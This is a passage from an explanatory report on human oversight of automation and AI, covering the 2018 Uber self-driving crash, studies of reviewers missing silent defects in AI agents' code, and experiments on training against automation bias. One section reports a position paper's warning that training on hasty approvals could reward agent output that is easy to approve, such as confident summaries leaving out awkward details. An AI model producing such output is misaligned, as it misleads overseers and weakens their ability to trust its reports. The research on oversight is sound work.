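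Volvo had also equipped the car with collision warning and with automatic emergency braking, which did not depend on her attention. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, its braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British test centre that re-enacted the crash with a dummy found that a standard car either stopped in time or slowed down significantly.

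The operator could have prevented the crash, and she fails the foresight test because Uber prohibited phone use and had told her so in training. The substitution test is less clear because other operators broke the phone rule too. Uber caught 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018, even though supervisors rarely watched the video from inside the cars. It dismissed nine and gave the other nine remedial training. Nobody recorded how many videos the supervisors had checked, so we can't calculate how common phone use was.

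The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and called her long distraction a typical effect of complacency. For choosing a fix, the best conclusion is that she could have caught the error, but her working conditions made her likely to miss it. Uber had good reason to discipline her for using her phone, but her replacement would have driven the same uneventful loops alone at night, with almost no chance that anyone would review the video.

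More of the same training would have added little. She had completed a three-week course that included practice with motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians stepping into the road, and the NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge or experience as a factor.

Uber eventually changed far more than the operator's role. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking even when it could only reduce the force of a crash. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber also limited tests to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when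 the driver looks away for several seconds. New operators received at least 30 hours of instruction before driving. Because Uber made all these changes together and resumed testing on such a small scale, no one could tell from later crash figures how much the training contributed.

### Overseers who check and still miss the error

The Tempe operator was not watching. Other overseers check the AI's work and still miss the error, which seems to be common with AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied tests fail in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, so the code was wrong but passed the tests. The researchers had warned everyone that the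 tests covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the required tests. In 23 cases the checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to review its own code. In 40 cases participants examined a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those checks produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five cases, the participant had that evidence on the screen but did not realise what it meant.

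One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and a refund of the same amount would, because the balance should then be zero.

It is therefore better for an investigator to ask whether the overseer's check could have revealed this particular error than to ask "did you check?", which yields very little information. The overseer's confidence doesn't help either. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the missed defects for which they gave a rating. Activity logs can also mislead. Participants spent a larger share of the time without typing on tasks where they fixed the defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so a lack of typing doesn't prove inattention.

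The experiment works as a substitution test because about a dozen people faced each defect. The share who fixed it ranged from 8% for the hardest defect to 75% for the refund error. A reviewer who missed the refund error might need individual help, since most colleagues would have caught it, but it would make no sense to single out someone who missed the hardest defect. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the gap suggests that a "comparable colleague" should have similar skill in the underlying task.

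The agent's most recent work may also affect whether an overseer catches an error. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, a single good output may be enough to make an overseer less vigilant, and investigators should look at the last few outputs before a miss as well as the agent's long-run record.

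Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and their catch rate then rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks led them to the defect. Feedback may have helped, though practice could explain some of the gain. The tasks were short, and at least one participant admitted trying less hard because nothing was at stake. Professional reviewers might check important code more carefully, but they also have much more code to review.

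### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can properly review them, and it keeps asking for permission to continue. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. They also get out of practice, as Bainbridge's plant operators did, and newcomers may never learn to do the work they are approving.

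Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could reinforce itself. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version, hasty approvals will reward output that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries that leave out awkward details. They present this as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. This explains why overseeing agents is hard, but it doesn't show that people fail to get better at it. The coding experiment offers a little evidence on this, since participants who often used agents were no better at fixing silent defects than those who seldom did. Mitchell and colleagues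 also address the objection that clearer explanations and logs will solve the problem. They say that these are necessary but still depend on the overseer's attention, and cannot relieve someone who has been approving requests for hours.

This is a position paper without experiments of its own, and some of the evidence it cites is developers' accounts of their own boredom. Still, it gives investigators a reason to look further back than the shift in which the error happened. They could ask how many requests the overseer had approved that day and when the person last did the task without AI. The answers also matter for deciding who should act. Mitchell and colleagues think the burden now falls almost entirely on users. They want developers to build interfaces that support careful review, and deployers to provide breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI. They also recommend training,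 for instance in recognising one's own fatigue, but don't expect any single measure to be enough.

### Keeping the records

How accurately an incident can be reconstructed depends on the records kept. The framework by Ezell and colleagues lists the records that developers and deployers of agents should keep, and sorts the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors include training data and the software around the model. Contextual factors include unclear instructions, faulty tools and malicious text on a web page. Cognitive errors are cases where the agent overlooks or misreads something, or chooses or carries out an action badly.

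These cognitive errors are the agent's, and the framework has no category for the overseer's screen, workload or authority. A deployer can therefore answer only some of the six questions from the framework's records. The right-hand column below lists suggestions for what they would need to add.

| Question | Records in Ezell and colleagues' framework | What the deployer would need to add |
|---|---|---|
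| What did the screen show? | The agent's outputs and the system version | The display as the overseer saw it |
| What independent evidence was there? | Web pages, files and tool results that the agent received | Which of these the overseer could open, and any other sources |
| How much time was there? | Times of the agent's actions | When the case reached the overseer, and any deadline |
| What else was the person doing? | Nothing | Staffing, workload and other duties |
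| How many correct outputs came before? | Earlier activity logs and a history of system changes | The overseer's past approvals and corrections |
| Could the person stop the system? | The tools and access that the agent had | Who could stop it, how, and whether anyone ever had |

To classify human factors, Ezell and colleagues point to the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which aviation investigators use. It has four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, supervision, and the organisation as a whole. The Tempe crash would have an entry at each level: the operator's phone use, the long drives alone, the videos that nobody reviewed, and the lack of a dedicated safety manager in the company division.

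A deployer that waits two months to ask whether its overseer could have caught an error may find that the logs are gone. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored its models' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt for no storage.

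## Training against automation bias: the aviation and process-control experiments

The source usually cited for the view that training does not cure automation bias is Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) literature review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that the bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that simple practice does not overcome automation complacency. They found the bias in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals. If training really has no effect, an organisation that pays for a course in response to a missed error wastes the money.

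The evidence on training came mainly from two groups of psychologists. Linda Skitka in Chicago and Kathleen Mosier in San Francisco used a simplified flight simulator, and Manzey's laboratory in Berlin used a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. The automated aids were conventional programs that raised alarms and recommended actions. Between them, the groups tried three kinds of training: telling people to verify the aid's advice, telling them about automation bias, and letting them experience the aid's failures. The three kinds produced quite different results.

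### Telling people to verify, and telling them about the bias

Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, begins with an experiment on 80 students. They used a joystick to track a moving target and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

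Despite this general warning, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, out of 100, that it failed to announce. Students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. On six other occasions the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. They underestimated the aid's reliability, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, so too high an opinion of it does not explain these errors. The aid was still useful overall, since students who had it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning about cockpit design.

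Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether training or a second person would reduce automation bias. The NASA report details what is evidently the same experiment, in which 144 students took part, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. The experimenters told some students that they *could* check the aid's directives against the instruments, as in the earlier experiment, and told others that they *must* check every directive. They gave the rest the same order to check, but also explained that people tend to over-rely on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with each directive.

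Participants given the usual instructions, which said they could check, followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong directives. Those told they had to check followed 3.31, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Those who were also told about the bias followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the group given the usual instructions. Neither the on-screen prompt nor a second person made a difference. Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six, and none of the training reduced them.

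The explanation therefore helped where the order alone did not, although people who had heard it still followed more than 40% of the wrong directives. It probably failed to reduce omission errors because nothing prompted participants to check the gauges when the aid was silent, as a directive would have. The joystick task also needed constant attention, and knowing about omission errors probably did not free up any of it.

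The result for pairs is less decisive than it looks because the co-pilots also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which may have kept them from watching the gauges. The problems stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. A parallel NASA experiment with pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

### Letting people experience the failures

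The Berlin experiments recorded how much people checked the aid's diagnoses. Participants supervised the life-support system, in which valves occasionally leaked or sensors broke. The aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. To verify the diagnosis, participants had to click on tank levels, flow rates or graphs, which let the computer log every reading they opened. Each reading stayed visible for ten seconds. Participants also had to write down a reading every minute and respond to a signal that appeared at random.

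Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, recruited 24 engineering students and analysed data from 23. On the first day, the students practised finding faults by hand. On the second, they learned to use the aid, and the researchers warned all of them that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid then handled all ten practice faults correctly for half of the students, but did not respond to two of the ten for the rest, who also received feedback from the experimenter on how well they had detected the faults.

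In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The second group also checked the instruments more often while the aid was silent, at about 19 clicks a minute compared with 14.

When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the two groups were almost level, at 22% and 18%. One failure during the test had apparently taught the first group what the others had learned in training. The training helped by teaching people this before the first failure that counted, which is a considerable benefit in a hospital, where that failure involves a patient.

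The same training did not reduce commission errors. At the end of the test the aid named the wrong fault, and 74% of the students accepted its diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups.

Earlier work in the same laboratory had exposed trainees to wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. According to Bahner and colleagues, these trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been told that the aid might fail. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that 21% of participants in one such experiment, about five of 24, accepted a wrong diagnosis in the test. These numbers are too small to show whether the extra checking prevented errors.

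Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey ran a larger experiment, described in *Misuse of automation* (2010) and in a 2012 article by Manzey and colleagues. The 88 engineering students had all passed a test of finding faults by hand, and the researchers had warned them to always cross-check the aid. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave everyone either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

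Nine of the 44 students experiencing their first failure accepted the wrong diagnosis (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had already experienced one (4.5%). It made no significant difference whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times between failures.

An early failure also affected students' checking for longer than it affected their trust in the aid. In the sessions with 20 correct diagnoses, students rated their trust much lower after the early failure, and that trust took most of the session to recover. Their checking did not fall as their trust returned. They opened 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% among students who had not seen the aid fail, and they took no longer to reach a decision. When the aid failed a second time, their trust dropped again, but by less than the first time.

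The table compares the three kinds of training. All participants in the Berlin experiments had been warned to cross-check, so the effect of experiencing a failure was in addition to any effect of the warning.

| Training | Commission errors | Omission errors |
|---|---|---|
| Order to verify (Skitka and colleagues) | 3.31 out of 6, against 3.84 with the usual instructions (no reliable difference) | No effect |
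| Order to verify and explanation of the bias (Skitka and colleagues) | 2.59 out of 6, against 3.84 | No effect |
| Experience of missed alarms (Bahner and colleagues) | No effect | 18% of people, against 80%, at the first missed alarm |
| Experience of a wrong diagnosis (Reichenbach and colleagues) | 4.5% of people, against 20% | Not tested |

### Why the lesson did not carry over

Students who had experienced missed alarms became more careful about the aid's alarms but kept trusting its diagnoses, which had all been correct in training. In the laboratory's earlier work, trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses likewise checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look at the instruments any more often while the aid was silent.

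The two kinds of error also call for different habits. To catch a fault that set off no alarm, an operator has to keep looking at the instruments when nothing seems wrong. To catch a wrong diagnosis, the operator has to compare it with particular readings after an alarm has sounded. In the study by Bahner and colleagues, students who made one kind of error were no more likely to make the other.

Bahner and colleagues regard this specificity as desirable, because an operator who distrusted the whole aid after one failure would waste effort checking functions that worked well. They note that Muir and Moray had earlier found distrust spreading from one function of a system to another, so people may not always judge each function separately. They conclude that training should include failures of every function the aid performs. If the finding holds for the head-scan software, showing radiologists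 bleeds that it missed would make them check low-scoring scans more carefully, but might not make them more sceptical of a high score for a healthy patient.

### Checking without taking anything in

In the first of the two experiments that Manzey and colleagues published in 2012, 18 students accepted wrong diagnostic advice, although 11 of them had looked at all the readings they needed to reject it. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

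In the 88-person experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked the student what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped at least one necessary reading and five had opened them all. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of the four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway, and he could give no clear reason.

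Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Bainbridge's log-keeping operators had the same problem. It may help explain why ordering people to verify achieves so little, since they can obey the order and still miss the error.

### How far the results apply

All the training results come from students. Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts also show automation bias, but we can't infer from this whether experts would respond to training in the same way. Experts know the task better, but may have years of experience with systems that hardly ever fail.

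The samples are also small. The result for missed alarms comes from about ten people in each group. In the 88-person experiment, the difference between nine errors and two is statistically significant, but it would not have been by the same test if the group with two errors had made one more.

The researchers tested people within hours of the training or the early failure. The longest session lasted two hours, so the finding that checking stayed high after a failure is weak evidence of how people would behave over the following month. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that effects that take months or years to develop in real work had to fit into a few hours in the laboratory.

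The aids in these experiments failed far more often than a good AI system would. In the test by Bahner and colleagues, the aid failed on three of the last five faults. The longest run of correct diagnoses in the 88-person experiment was 20. An overseer of medical software might have to stay alert through hundreds of correct outputs between errors, which nobody in these experiments had to do.

Checking was also unusually conclusive, because the instruments were always right and a trained participant who read them attentively could be sure when the aid was wrong. A radiologist looking at a faint shadow on a scan has no such instrument. Participants in the simulation also found out quickly when a repair was wrong, because the alarm stayed red, whereas a hospital may learn of a missed bleed days later or not at all. Overseers can learn from failures only if they find out about them.

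More suspicion can also lead to under-reliance, which these experiments did not measure well. Reichenbach and colleagues counted the people who accepted a wrong diagnosis but did not report how many correct diagnoses people rejected.

### Which part of the 2010 conclusion holds

None of the training eliminated automation bias. In the best result, two of 44 people still accepted a wrong diagnosis, under conditions that made errors easy to confirm. Parasuraman and Manzey were right that training cannot prevent automation bias, if "prevent" means that the errors stop. An organisation should therefore not rely on training alone where one missed error could kill someone.

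The conclusion is too strong if it means that training has no effect. Explaining the bias reduced commission errors by about a third, and experiencing a failure reduced errors of the kind people had experienced by more than that. Manzey himself seems to favour the weaker reading. The 2012 article suggests that training designers consider giving operators practical experience of failures, and cites the 2010 review in support.

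The phrase "training or instructions" also covers measures that performed very differently. The order to verify had no reliable effect in Skitka's experiment. Of the three measures, it most resembles the reminders and talks with a manager that hospitals often use after an accident. These experiments therefore give the least support to telling the radiologist to check more carefully next time, and the most to practice with scans that the software got wrong.

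## Training against automation bias: experiments with current AI

Few experiments with current AI have given people practice with a system's failures. Most have tested general courses on language models or short warnings that AI makes mistakes. The results are mixed, and the trial with the longest course could not measure whether the course helped.

### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions, and could consult conventional reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

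Half of the physicians, chosen at random, had access to recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, graded the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

The group with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the sound-advice group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. Reading the advice was optional, but according to NEJM Clinician about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

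These averages cover all six cases, although only three came with flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the second group scored only about 62% on the cases with flawed advice.

### The missing control group

The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect these physicians from automation bias. It cannot show whether the course helped, because everyone tested had taken it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, makes the same point.

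Trained physicians lost 14 points when the advice was flawed, but this result doesn't show whether the course helped. If untrained physicians would have lost 28 points to the same errors, the course halved the damage. If they would have lost 14, it had no effect, and if they would have lost only seven, it made physicians more trusting. To find out which is true, researchers would need four groups: trained and untrained physicians, each given either sound or flawed advice.

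The trial also had no group that worked without AI. Sound advice probably raised the first group's scores, so part of the gap may come from the second group missing that help rather than being harmed.

The same team's next trial also included only physicians with AI training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a nudge against automation bias on 72 physicians. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial with 60 physicians, who were also all trained. Trials like these can measure the effect of a nudge or of access to a language model, but not the effect of training, because they have no untrained group for comparison.

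Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection to the 44-physician trial, which is that wrong information from any source would have the same effect. Sánchez cites some evidence for this from an experiment that gave physicians identical wrong advice but told some it came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert. Accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both groups.

The objection doesn't make the errors any less harmful, but it affects what a course should teach. If physicians would follow a confident colleague just as readily, a lesson on how language models work addresses only the source of the advice. They may need more practice in testing a diagnosis against the evidence, whether it came from a model or a colleague.

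### Whether experience protects

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. As Sánchez describes the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

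| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did considerably better when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those ratings wrong. When the suggestion was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a department that looked only at overall accuracy might not notice which of its readers could catch an AI error. The size of the effect could be quite different in ordinary screening, because the suggestions in the experiment were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the ratings.

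A smaller study more closely resembles the missed bleed, because the AI failed to flag some cancers. Ten breast-screening readers from England's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers were professionals doing a familiar task, and their unaided results show that they could have found many of the cancers they missed with AI. Sánchez treats the result as preliminary, since the study had few readers and deliberately included many AI errors.

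Experience with AI may have a different effect from experience with the task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a suggestion said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

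The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did, whether the rates are taken from the text of Kahn and colleagues' paper (6.5% and 11.6%) or from its summary tables (14% and 23%). The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested, while the public switched at about the same rate in both cases. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets trust AI more appropriately and that military education may be the reason, though they say they cannot prove it.

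Several things other than training could explain why the cadets switched their answers less often. They identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in the practice round, compared with 52% for the public, and guessing would give 50%. People who are good at a task have less reason to change their answers. The public took the test in 2022, in nine countries, and the cadets took it in 2025, after AI tools had become much more common. A low switching rate is also not good in itself, because some of the advice was right. The study is therefore weak evidence that training reduces over-reliance, and it cannot separate the effect of AI lessons from other differences between the cadets and the public.

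Studies that only measure people's existing knowledge of AI have had mixed results. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, cite one in which clinicians unfamiliar with machine learning were seven times more likely than very familiar ones to choose a treatment in line with the AI's recommendation. But Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT the most. People who know about AI differ in other ways from those who don't, so an employer can't infer from either result what effect a course would have.

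### Short lessons and warnings

Puppart and Aru tested a lesson in an experiment with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. The students were given eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT. Four answers were right and four were wrong but looked plausible. Before starting, 19 randomly chosen students spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other 17 read only a brief general introduction.

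Students who read the lesson accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group. With so few students, that difference could easily be due to chance, and the data are compatible with anything from a 27-point reduction to a 13-point increase. The lesson more clearly increased under-reliance. Students who read it rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19% in the other group.

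Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson made students more distrustful in general, because general distrust should also have reduced their acceptance of wrong answers. But that acceptance did fall slightly, and the sample was too small to rule out a real reduction, so general distrust remains a plausible explanation.

The students may also have been unable to tell good answers from bad. After rejecting a wrong answer, they had to choose from four alternatives, and they chose correctly in only 22 of 69 cases, little better than guessing. Students who thought for longer accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. A lesson about ChatGPT could make them more suspicious, but it could not teach them the maths they needed to identify the wrong answers.

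Other short texts have done better. Puppart and Aru cite a five-minute text by Morrill and Noetel (2023) that reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. In another experiment they cite, Chiang and Yin (2021) reduced over-reliance by warning people that an AI model performed worse on unfamiliar data. The warning gave people a reason to be more careful with some cases than with others.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested simpler warnings. Participants played clinicians and classified tissue images by whether most of the cells were dark or light. They saw 60 images with AI advice and then 25 without it. The AI was wrong on ten of the 60, always on images with the same narrow majority of one colour, so an attentive person could see the errors.

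The first experiment divided 175 students into three groups. One was told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, one that 80% were correct, and one nothing about its accuracy. When the AI was wrong, these groups misclassified 13%, 20% and 29% of the images respectively. The only reliable difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the uninformed group, and it appeared only in the later images with AI advice. The difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups could be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that mentioning errors works better than giving the same information as a success rate.

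The second experiment replaced the percentages with a general message that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Among 198 people recruited online, those who saw the message made the same error as the AI on about 17% of the relevant images, compared with about 30% for those who did not. The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group that worked without AI. The message made no reliable difference while the AI was on. Warned participants misclassified 32% of the images, unwarned participants 35%, and people working without AI 4%.

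Vicente and Matute still see a benefit from the warning in the third experiment after the AI was switched off. Unwarned participants then had a 24% error rate on the same kind of image, reliably higher than the 6% among people who had never had AI advice. Warned participants had a 15% error rate, which was not reliably higher than 6%. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ reliably from each other, so this is weak evidence that the warning helped.

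None of the three experiments showed much sign that warnings made people reject correct advice. But the task was so easy that people seldom misclassified an image when the AI was right. Warnings might lead people to reject more correct advice when the AI's answers are harder to check.

The warnings may have achieved little because participants already knew the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, more than 80% of participants in both AI groups reported noticing errors, and both groups estimated the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. Yet they still followed the AI on about a third of the images it got wrong. Skitka's students had done much the same, even though they underestimated their aid's reliability.

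In two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, people classified images with AI advice that became worse over time. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse, according to a summary by the German research centre TRR 318.

Scepticism does more harm when the AI is better. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians scored 76% on difficult cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why the physicians gained so little. If they dismissed correct suggestions, one of the explanations Goh and colleagues propose, training them to be more sceptical would make their results worse.

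### Practice with prompts and answers

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French school for pupils aged about 13 to 15. The workshop covered how language models produce text and why they make mistakes. Pupils then worked in small groups to predict whether a prompt would get a good answer, try it, evaluate the result and revise the prompt if necessary. The exercises were unrelated to the science problems in the later test.

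Two days later, 116 pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Of these, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three of the prompts left out important information, so the chatbot would probably give a vague or incomplete answer. The workshop pupils accepted 51.5% of these poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the other group.

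The groups accepted complete prompts at similar rates, 74.4% and 79.2%, so the workshop did not make pupils noticeably more likely to reject good ones. Only the pupils who had not attended tended to get worse answers when they replaced a good prompt with their own. Final scores differed only modestly, at 11.4 and 10.3 out of 20.

Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. They also had to exclude 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Pupils in the comparison group had no earlier session to attend, so excluding these 27 could have left the workshop group with a larger share of pupils who attend reliably. The follow-up result is too large to dismiss easily, but the selection of pupils might explain a one-point difference in final scores.

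The main measures also don't capture over-reliance directly, because accepting a poor prompt is a mistake in how someone uses the chatbot. The workshop pupils did judge the chatbot's answers more accurately, which is closer to an overseer's job.

### Teaching people where the model fails

Another approach is to find out which kinds of question an AI model gets wrong and teach those to its users. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures to decide whether a pattern of failure is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones.

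For example, suppose the head-scan software makes 20 errors in a month. Eight are on scans of patients with metal implants, and the software handles another 16 such scans correctly. The pattern's coverage is 8/20, or 40%, and its error ratio is 8/16, or 0.5. Radiologists who learned to distrust the score on these scans could catch up to 40% of the errors by giving extra attention to only 24 scans.

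In an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues (2023), teaching people a model's failure patterns made them more accurate when they classified images with AI help, but not when they answered exam questions with GPT-3.5. Stringham and colleagues suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure, because someone may correctly decide not to trust the model on a question and still not know the answer.

In one experiment, 20 people predicted when GPT-3.5 would fail on 20 exam questions, were taught its strengths and weaknesses, and then repeated the test with the same questions. Eighteen of the 20 improved. The share of correct predictions rose from 13% to 87% for questions on global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios, apparently because people applied what they had been taught to questions it did not fit.

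The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same questions twice. Most participants were doctoral students in language technology or their friends. Predicting an error is also only part of an overseer's job. A radiologist who expects the AI to misread a scan helps the patient only if they can read it correctly themselves or pass it to someone who can.

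The approach may become harder as models improve. Stringham and colleagues looked for patterns with an error ratio of at least 0.5 in a large set of school maths problems. They found five for GPT-3.5, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, but only one for the stronger GPT-4o, which accounted for 11.2%. Where the stakes are high, a hospital could also teach patterns with a lower error ratio, but its staff would then have more to remember. The hospital would have to recheck the patterns after every model update, or radiologists might watch for errors that the software no longer makes and miss new ones.

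### Considering both answers first

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people online to answer difficult two-choice questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Before consulting the model, half of them had to read its arguments for both answers. Making people consider the alternative is an established remedy for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

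Reading both arguments made people more accurate on questions the model got wrong, but did not improve their accuracy overall. The model was right on three-quarters of the questions, so reading both arguments may have led people to abandon some correct answers, or the gain may have been too small to affect the total. Reading the arguments was a step in the task, so an organisation would have to build that step into its work to get the same effect.

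In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who checked GPT-4's long answers by researching them online became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. This is a problem for courses that only tell staff to verify AI output, because a search can turn up material that seems to support a wrong answer.

Follow-up questions do not always help either. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly, perhaps because they asked more about harder questions. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people with the model had done well by answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest, an advantage that shrinks as models come to know more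 than their users.

### What separates the more successful interventions

The table lists the interventions by what people learned or did. Percentages compare people who had the intervention with those who did not.

| Study | What people learned or did | Effect on over-reliance | Effect on under-reliance | Strength of design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 20-hour AI-literacy course | Unknown | Unknown | Randomised the advice but not the training; 44 physicians |
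| Puppart and Aru | Text on how ChatGPT works and fails | 49% of wrong answers accepted, against 56% (no reliable difference) | Increase: 37% of right answers rejected, against 19% | Randomised, but only 36 students |
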